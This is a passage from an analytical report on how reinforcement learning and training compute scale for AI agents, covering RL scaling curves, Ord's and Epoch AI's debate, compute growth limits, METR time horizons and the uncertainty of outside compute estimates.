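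On the easier problems, extra attempts mostly made the model more consistent, so it more often got all of four tries right. On the harder ones, they increased the share of problems it solved at least once in four tries. Varying the number of problems per update changed scores on the easier set by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for varying the number of attempts.

In these results, runs with few attempts per problem levelled off early, while runs with more attempts kept improving. A ceiling fitted to runs with 16 attempts per problem, the standard setting for ScaleRL, may therefore partly reflect that setting. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts, but they kept the total batch size fixed and tested a much narrower range. The best number of attempts also depends on the number of training problems. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues used only 500 problems instead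 of 6,000, the best number of attempts stopped rising at 256, and 512 caused overfitting, in which a model gets better at its training problems but worse at new ones.

### Evidence from long tasks with tools

Khatri and colleagues left RL for agents to future work. The clearest curves for agent tasks since then come from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training two models with RL on programming, general office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity. Each update used about 25,000 attempts. The attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, roughly ten times the length limit in most of the ScaleRL runs.

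| Model | Active parameters | Cost of RL | DeepSWE score before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 15 billion | $0.9 million | 48.7 → 65.7 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | $2.6 million | 58.4 → 72.6 |

On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, each model's failure rate fell by about a third after RL, and the smaller model then scored higher than the larger one had before RL. The larger model's RL training used 2.9 times as much compute, but it has 2.8 times as many active parameters, so the two were probably trained on about the same amount of RL data.

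Scores rose steadily with spending, so RL clearly still works when attempts are this long. But Xiaomi did not fit a curve to the early part of either run and test whether it predicted the rest. The cost covers all four kinds of task, so it is impossible to say how much the improvement in programming alone would have cost.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, by Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026), tests a scaling law for tool-using agents, but without RL. The researchers generated 458,752 tasks in 64 simulated apps and trained 849 models on different selections of them. The models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, because running RL for every selection would have been "prohibitively expensive". The scaling formula accounts for the variety of apps and databases as well as the number of tasks. On runs with up to 16 times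 the compute used for fitting, its average error was 0.03 on a normalised score, compared with 0.17 for a formula that counted only tasks. As the budget grew, new tools and databases became more useful than more tasks with the same tools.

If RL behaves similarly, a law based on compute alone will predict agents' performance poorly, because it leaves out the variety of their training environments. *SWE-growth* (2026), a small study of software agents, is consistent with this. Increasing the number of source tasks from 101 to 1,000 raised the score on software repair from 32.0% to 33.3%, while the score on a separate command-line test fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. The drop is small enough that it may be noise, but there is no sign that ten times as many tasks of one kind produced a more general agent.

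The reward also affects how much a larger model helps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models to plan trips using tools. Going from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the success rate by 15.8 points with one reward design and by 7.1 with another.

### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford gives the most pessimistic reading of the evidence. His paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares the two ways RL-trained models improve: more RL during training, and more tokens spent on each answer.

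One estimate is based on a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Each shows scores on AIME over a hundredfold increase in compute. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with more compute per answer, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3 fits this estimate, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

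Ord found a similar ratio between finished models. OpenAI's o3, which used about ten times as much RL as o1, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had the same advantage over o3, which would fit the ratio if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL as o3. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison does not test the ratio.

Ord then extends the estimate to pretraining. Citing Jones's Hex study and later work from Epoch AI, he estimates that the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between GPT generations improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times as much compute per answer. For the same gain, RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as compute per answer, so matching one GPT generation through RL would take a millionfold increase.

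Developers could ignore this inefficiency while RL was a small share of training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10) ÷ 2, or 5.5. Ord expected one or two more improvements from cheap RL beyond GPT-5. After that, most further gains would have to come from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

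### How much can a model learn from one attempt?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord proposes that the explanation is how little information RL gives a model. He estimates that each token in pretraining provides up to 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run, since a trained model can already guess much of the text. An RL attempt that ends in success or failure provides at most 1 bit, however long it is. The average is 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely, and 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate.

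A model that learns only whether it succeeded gets at most one bit of information per attempt. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens per attempt, it is 3 million times less. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning therefore produces deep but narrow skill, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs.

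He acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that a bit of information about success at a useful task may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. Developers can also give more detailed rewards. Xiaomi spent 12.7% of the larger MiMo model's RL budget on grading, partly so that an AI grader could distinguish solutions that all passed the tests.

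The information argument cannot by itself explain the shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount, C_mid in the S-shaped formula would be 10,000 times larger, but A and B would stay the same. On a logarithmic scale, the curve would move to the right without becoming flatter. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues. This could happen if attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many attempts, which would halve the slope.

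### Epoch AI's reply

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts part of the argument. It agrees that when a model can solve a task by using more tokens, adding tokens is often more efficient than adding RL, and that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well.

Its first objection is that the evidence is thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without absolute numbers, and such slopes can depend on details that OpenAI has not disclosed. The missing numbers matter less than the objection suggests, because a later version of the o1 chart marks the relative increase in compute, which is enough to calculate a slope on a logarithmic scale. A more serious problem is that there are only a few points, all from one company and mostly from one mathematics test.

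Epoch AI also argues that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If OpenAI's methods had improved by that much, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100, the same factor as for longer answers. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL ran at a much smaller scale than o3, so this is only an illustration. A steeper curve helps only until performance nears the curve's ceiling.

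Its last objection concerns the cost of longer answers. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

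### Which claims hold up?

Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts seems reasonable when checked against independent Qwen runs by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, which also used AIME problems. His two readings give a slope of about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The slopes fitted to the Qwen runs are equivalent to 13 points with mathematics alone and 22 with programming added.

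The same runs support Epoch AI's warning about relying on the factor of 10,000. At 13 points per tenfold increase in compute, climbing from 20% to 80% would take about 40,000 times as much compute, and at 22 points it would take about 550 times as much. Adding 5,000 programming problems was enough to cause that difference. The S-shaped fits put the two runs' ceilings at 36% and 47%, so neither would ever reach 80%. The factor of 10,000 is best treated as a description of o1 and o3 on one kind of test.

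The millionfold estimate is much weaker. Jones found that ten times as much training was worth about 15 times as much search in Hex, so 100 times as much training would be worth 225 times as much search, not 1,000. Squaring 225 to double the orders of magnitude gives about 50,000. The estimate therefore falls from a million by a factor of 20 if Ord uses Jones's figure, and neither of his sources studied RL for language-model agents.

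Ord's point about costs does not depend on these numbers, because once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, developers can no longer increase it tenfold at little extra cost. Better methods and more varied tasks can still produce larger gains from the same budget, as they did in the ScaleRL and Apple experiments. Agents have improved greatly since November 2025, but developers changed their pretraining, training tasks and answer lengths at the same time, so the improvement does not settle how well RL scales.

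Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions about the cost of longer answers. Ord estimates that one early reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the model it was probably built from. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, cheaper tokens would offset that increase in about one and a half to two years for someone who wants the same ability. Someone who always wants the most capable agent would keep paying for long answers, because harder tasks usually take more steps.

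## How fast is training compute growing, and how far can the trend be extended?

The compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown roughly four- or fivefold a year since about 2010. An influential 2018 estimate was higher, at more than elevenfold a year, largely because it included DeepMind's Go programs. The four- to fivefold rate fits public estimates up to mid-2025, but the world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly, so developers can sustain that rate only by giving their training runs a growing share of the chips. The trend covers the largest AI systems of any kind, which since 2020 have mostly been language models, and we can infer little from it about open-ended agents.

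### From 3.4 months to six

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth by a factor of 11.5 a year (2^(12/3.4)). Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, the usual figure for Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold rise.

Two months later, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Growth at that rate did stop. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run of May 2020 would have used over 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero had in October 2017. GPT-3, released that month, used at most about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

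OpenAI's fit used only about 15 data points. In 2022, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with more than 120 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. In a 2024 update, it found that training compute for frontier models, meaning the largest of their time, grew four to five times a year.

| Estimate | Systems covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
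| OpenAI, 2018 | Large, well-known systems from 2012 on | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Before deep learning | 20 months | 1.5× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Deep learning, from about 2010 | 6 months | 4× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Unusually large systems, from 2015–16 | 10 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Frontier models | 5.2–6 months | 4–5× |

### Why the slope depends on the choice of systems

The estimated growth rate of training compute can change a lot depending on the choice of systems, start date or end date. The table below compares pairs of systems, using 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet, OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

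| From | To | Increase | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 300,000× | 3.4 months | 12× |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 630,000× | 4.8 months | 5.7× |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1 billion× | 5.2 months | 5.0× |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 3,300× | 8.0 months | 2.8× |
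| GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1,600× | 5.8 months | 4.2× |

Training compute appears to grow faster if the measured period ends with AlphaGo Zero, and slower if it begins there. Most systems of its time learned from a fixed collection of images or text, which limited how much compute their developers could usefully use. Self-play has no such limit, and AlphaGo Zero also ran its network 1,600 times for every move. Epoch AI puts the large corporate projects that began in 2015 and 2016 in a separate group because they used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other systems of the same year. If a trend line starts with ordinary systems and ends with these projects, the jump between the two groups looks like steady growth.

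A trend fitted only to record-setting systems is especially sensitive to outliers. One exceptional system can set the slope, because the following years in which nobody beats it don't appear in the data. According to Epoch AI's summary, training compute grew by a factor of 10 billion between 2010 and early 2022, which would be one doubling every 4.3 months, while its fit to the whole collection gives a doubling time of about six months. The factor of 10 billion presumably compares the biggest recent systems with ordinary earlier ones.

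Fitting a line to the ten largest systems at each date reduces the influence of any single one. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used this method on 41 models in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* and found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The factor rose to about 2.9 when they left out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs are harder to estimate. Some of the difference may come from dropping DeepMind's expensive game-playing agents, which ran on TPUs early in the period.

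### Extending the line from XLand

Ho's central estimate for DeepMind's XLand agents is 7.8 × 10²² FLOP in July 2021. December 2026 is 65 months later. Fivefold yearly growth gives

7.8 × 10²² × 5^(65/12) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and OpenAI's doubling time gives

7.8 × 10²² × 2^(65/3.4) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The answers differ by a factor of about 90. At $2 per GPU-hour and the speed DeepSeek achieved in pretraining V3, the smaller run would cost about $0.8 billion and the larger about $72 billion. Newer chips would reduce both figures, but $72 billion is far more than any published estimate for a training run.

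The first answer, which is for the end of 2026, is very close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. This is mostly a coincidence, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025, when the line from XLand was at only 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of that estimate.

The starting point is also very uncertain. Counting operations instead of hardware gives 1.6–6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for XLand, which the same fivefold growth raises to 1–4 × 10²⁵. Starting from Ho's estimate instead, fourfold growth gives 1.4 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI's ten-month doubling for large-scale systems gives 7 × 10²⁴. With so many possible choices, at least one would probably come close to some well-known model.

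More importantly, Grok 4 is a language model, not a successor to the XLand agents. Pretraining on text, a stage the XLand agents did not have, probably accounts for about half of its compute. The growth rate also comes from language models, and extrapolating it soon overestimates the compute used for agents that DeepMind trained in the same kind of world. The trend predicts about 9 × 10²³ FLOP for January 2023, but AdA, the direct successor to the XLand agents, took about 2.5 × 10²¹, or about 350 times less.

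### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the length of the run, the speed of each chip and utilisation, so their yearly growth factors multiply. Epoch AI estimates, from 38 large language models, that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Peak speed rose about sevenfold from Nvidia's A100 to the B300 in roughly five years, or 1.5 times a year. If total compute grew four to five times a year and utilisation stayed the same, the number of chips must have grown by a factor of

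4 to 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.5) ≈ 1.9 to 2.4 a year

Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer training runs. Based on the figures above, the share would be between a fifth and a quarter on a logarithmic scale, perhaps because those figures cover a different period.

Chip sales show how two of these drivers combine. Epoch AI estimates on its *AI scaling* page that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

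Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. Multiplying the two gives 3.2-fold annual growth, which is less than the four- to fivefold growth in compute. Cottier and colleagues note that their hardware trend covers 32-bit arithmetic and misses the gains from shorter number formats, which probably account for part of the gap.

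### How long can a run last?

Longer runs are the driver most likely to stop first. A developer who starts a run today commits to today's chips and methods, and a rival who waits can start with better ones. Suppose that both want to finish on the same date and that hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L then achieves effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

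which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3 times a year and hardware progress at 1.35 times, so

L = 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years

or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 14 months. On the present trend, runs reach that length around May 2027, though the range runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

If run length then stays fixed and nothing else changes, training compute growth slows from 4 to 5 times a year to about 3 to 3.6 times. Developers could make up for this by adding chips faster, including in the middle of a run. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the best run length would drop to less than five months, because faster research makes long runs a worse choice.

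### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Total installed capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to Epoch's November 2026 estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fivefold a year while the world total grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of it within about two to two and a half years.

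This limit constrains a single training run less, because each run uses only part of a company's chips. One rough assumption in the literature is that training takes a tenth of research compute and experiments take the rest. A developer could therefore keep increasing its largest run for a few years by cutting back on experiments, though this would slow the search for better methods. Serving customers also uses these chips, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

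The size of the largest data centre also limits training runs, because a run is easiest to manage at one site. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, which is faster than the growth in chip supply but slower than the growth in training compute, at four to five times a year.

Spending has so far grown fast enough to sustain the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Hardware performance per dollar also improves 1.35-fold a year, so at those rates Anthropic could buy 5.4 times as much compute each year and OpenAI 4 times as much. However, much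 of that compute serves customers rather than training models, and another two years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending to $640 billion a year.

Larger investments also take longer to turn into working chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | About 0 |
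| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre and power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

At fourfold annual growth, a company spending $40 billion a year would reach $300 billion a year in about 17 months. If that required new chip factories, someone would have had to start building them two or three years ago. Long lead times also make mistakes costlier, because a company has to commit the money before it knows whether the previous, smaller run was worthwhile.

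### Text and tasks

Under the usual compute-optimal rule, which increases model size and text together, fivefold annual growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much training text each year. In reconstructing a large 2026 model, Nesov assumes 156 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Two more years of growth at the compute-optimal rate would bring the figure to 780 trillion. Developers can repeat text, generate it with other models, or increase model size faster than the amount of text, but then they should expect less improvement per FLOP than the earlier trend suggests.

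Reinforcement learning (RL) needs tasks with reliable rewards. Software can generate unlimited attempts at these tasks, but training repeatedly on a small set leads to overfitting, and more tasks of one kind seem to help less than new tools and settings. The supply of useful tasks can therefore limit an RL run before the supply of chips does.

RL also cannot keep growing by the tenfold steps that OpenAI and xAI showed for o3 and Grok 4. If RL starts at 1% of training compute, two such steps make it about as large as pretraining, and a third would raise total training compute 5.5-fold, more than a year's normal growth. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If the budget grows fivefold a year, a tenfold step takes 17 months, whereas OpenAI released o3 four months after the full version of o1.

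### What compute buys in task length

None of this shows what an agent can do with the compute. The best-known measure of that is the time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a logistic curve relates an agent's chance of success to human working time. In its usual form,

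P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the estimates for recent years changed:

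| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The faster rates come partly from the choice of tasks. With the new task set, METR's time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, an older model, and rose by 55% to 214 minutes for GPT-5. These changes steepen the trend line even though the models are the same.

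Agents' ability on long tasks became harder to measure. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. By early 2026 the best agents could do most of the hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the upper limit of their ability. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

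METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that take people far longer. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of tasks that models can do doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

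### Is the trend an artefact of the measurement?

Two reanalyses suggest that the growth is real but the horizons are imprecise. METR treats its human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If METR's strongest testers took the hardest tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, but this can't be determined from the public data.

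*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. For 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may result from using task length to measure difficulty. This cannot explain the growth since 2025, which occurred above that range.

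A larger gap separates METR's tasks from ordinary work. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, and RL works best on tasks of this kind. The November update includes some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, though they graded the best model "borderline above the bar", and a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

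OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, gives figures for its own research tasks. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to these points, with 3 and 6 hours as the middle of each range, gives the following horizons:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
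|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 54 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.4 hours | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests, but from a level far below a working week. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range. Those figures are consistent with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes after an adjustment and argues that extrapolations of METR's chart are about 40 times too high. His criticism is strong for reliable work on messy tasks but weaker as a claim that progress has been slow, since on the same data agents became much more likely to finish long tasks.

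### Linking task length to training compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that time horizon and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic efficiency A. Then

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

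where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm, and ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. They also assume that experiments, which need compute too, are the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. If experimental and training compute grow together, A grows in proportion to them, and so does the horizon. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

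They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether ε is constant. Each family used the same methods, so differences between its models come mostly from compute. Over about four orders of magnitude, a single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too little text for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

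The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is thin. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. The trend also flattened somewhat at the top. Neither model family was trained with the large-scale RL used for later reasoning models, so we can infer little from the slope about how RL compute affects time horizons.

With compute growing 4.5 times a year, the slope implies that compute alone lengthens horizons about 2.0 times a year. Algorithms would have to lengthen them another 1.8 times a year to match METR's long-run growth of 3.6 times. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this takes a 3.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37. If the slope and compute growth had stayed the same, the tenfold yearly growth in METR's latest results would require a gain of about 36-fold a year.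 It seems more likely that the slope no longer describes current agents, whose developers have added RL, better tools and longer attempts.

### What would a slowdown in compute do?

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Agents would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

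They also tested two of their assumptions. When they counted researchers as well as compute as inputs to algorithmic progress, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. When they let ε decline as compute grows, as the flattening at the top suggests, the delay to one-week tasks increased from two years to seven.

Progress has already been faster than some of these dates imply. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and at 196 days per doubling the best agents would have reached 40 hours, or one working week, in mid-2027. METR reported a horizon of about that length in November 2026. A one-month horizon is about two more doublings away, which would take 7 months at the latest rate or 13 months at the long-run rate, so agents would reach it before the projected slowdown begins. The delays could still apply to longer tasks and higher reliability.

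Large differences between developers also complicate forecasts based on compute alone. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-5, which was released a month later. A slope of 0.45 would give Grok 4 a horizon 2.8 times as long as GPT-5's. On its older task set, METR estimated horizons of 109 minutes for Grok 4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5. The intervals are wide, but differences in methods and data apparently outweighed the tenfold difference in compute.

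The large increases in RL compute during 2025 were hard to see in the trend in time horizons, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought these increases might bring horizons of eight hours by August. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

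An agent's measured time horizon also depends on the compute it uses while working. METR sets a token limit for each attempt and checks that it was high enough, so a model that can make good use of more tokens can get a longer horizon without more training. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than computing power itself, and this makes long attempts cheaper. Training often teaches a model to use the extra tokens well, so the effects of training compute and run-time compute are hard to separate even in principle.

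The assumption that only compute limits algorithmic progress may also no longer hold. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out more compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. If it is roughly right, a slowdown in compute growth would delay agents less than Whitfill and colleagues predict, although AI systems that do research also need chips to run on.

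## Why do outside estimates of training compute go wrong?

Outside estimates of training compute often go wrong because outsiders lack facts such as the length of the run and the number of chips, active parameters, training tokens or rollouts. They also go wrong because people disagree about what belongs in the total. An analyst can include or leave out failed runs, experiments, teacher models, text written by a larger model, and a base model inherited from another company. This disagreement can change a total by a factor of ten, and publishing the missing facts would not settle it.

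### How missing facts add up

Both standard methods multiply several numbers, so the errors in those numbers multiply too. If an outsider knows each of four numbers only to within a factor of 2, the product could be off by a factor of 16. Independent errors partly cancel, so the likely error is smaller, about a factor of 4 (2^√4). For DeepMind's XLand agents, the plausible range still spanned a factor of 128.

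Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, each corresponding to a 90% interval. For two systems with the same label, the table shows how often the one with the higher estimate actually used more compute. These percentages were calculated for this report and assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

| Label | Error either way | Estimates 3 times apart | 10 times apart | 100 times apart |
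|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold | 88% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Likely | 10-fold | 71% | 88% | 99% |
| Speculative | 31-fold | 65% | 78% | 94% |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-5. If both estimates deserve Epoch's highest confidence label, Grok 4 almost certainly used more, but if both are speculative, there is more than a one-in-five chance that this ranking is wrong. A ranking is more reliable when both estimates rely on the same guess, such as the same utilisation, because an error in that guess cancels out in the comparison.

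An estimate can get the top confidence label even if Epoch AI had to guess the utilisation, because the usual range of 30% to 50% is narrow. MedBERT, a medical language model, gets the middle label. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate because the figures for its hardware and training time come from second-hand reports. Each label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a low label does not always mean that the compute figure is uncertain.

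Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In a version with 33 models, it rates nine estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight models have no figure, only a judgement that they passed the threshold. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed it.

### Inferring compute from test scores

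When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores. It collects scores for models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. It then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. A typical curve of this kind is

S = S_min + (S_max − S_min) ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (log₁₀C − m)))

where S is the score, C is training compute, S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest scores the curve allows, and k and m set its steepness and position. Solving for compute gives

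log₁₀C = m + (1/k) × ln((S − S_min) ÷ (S_max − S))

The compute estimate becomes very sensitive to small changes in score near the top of the scale. If guessing scores 25%, the ceiling is 100% and k is 2, a rise from 60% to 65% implies 1.4 times as much compute, while a rise from 90% to 95% implies 2.4 times as much.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known training compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while the method gave an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁴.

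DeepSeek-V2 shows the method's main weakness, which is that it overestimates the compute used by unusually efficient developers. The curve gives the compute that a model of ordinary efficiency would need for a given score. Algorithms also improve every year, so the method overestimates the compute used for newer models too. Epoch AI therefore declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, because they reach higher scores partly by using more compute for each answer.

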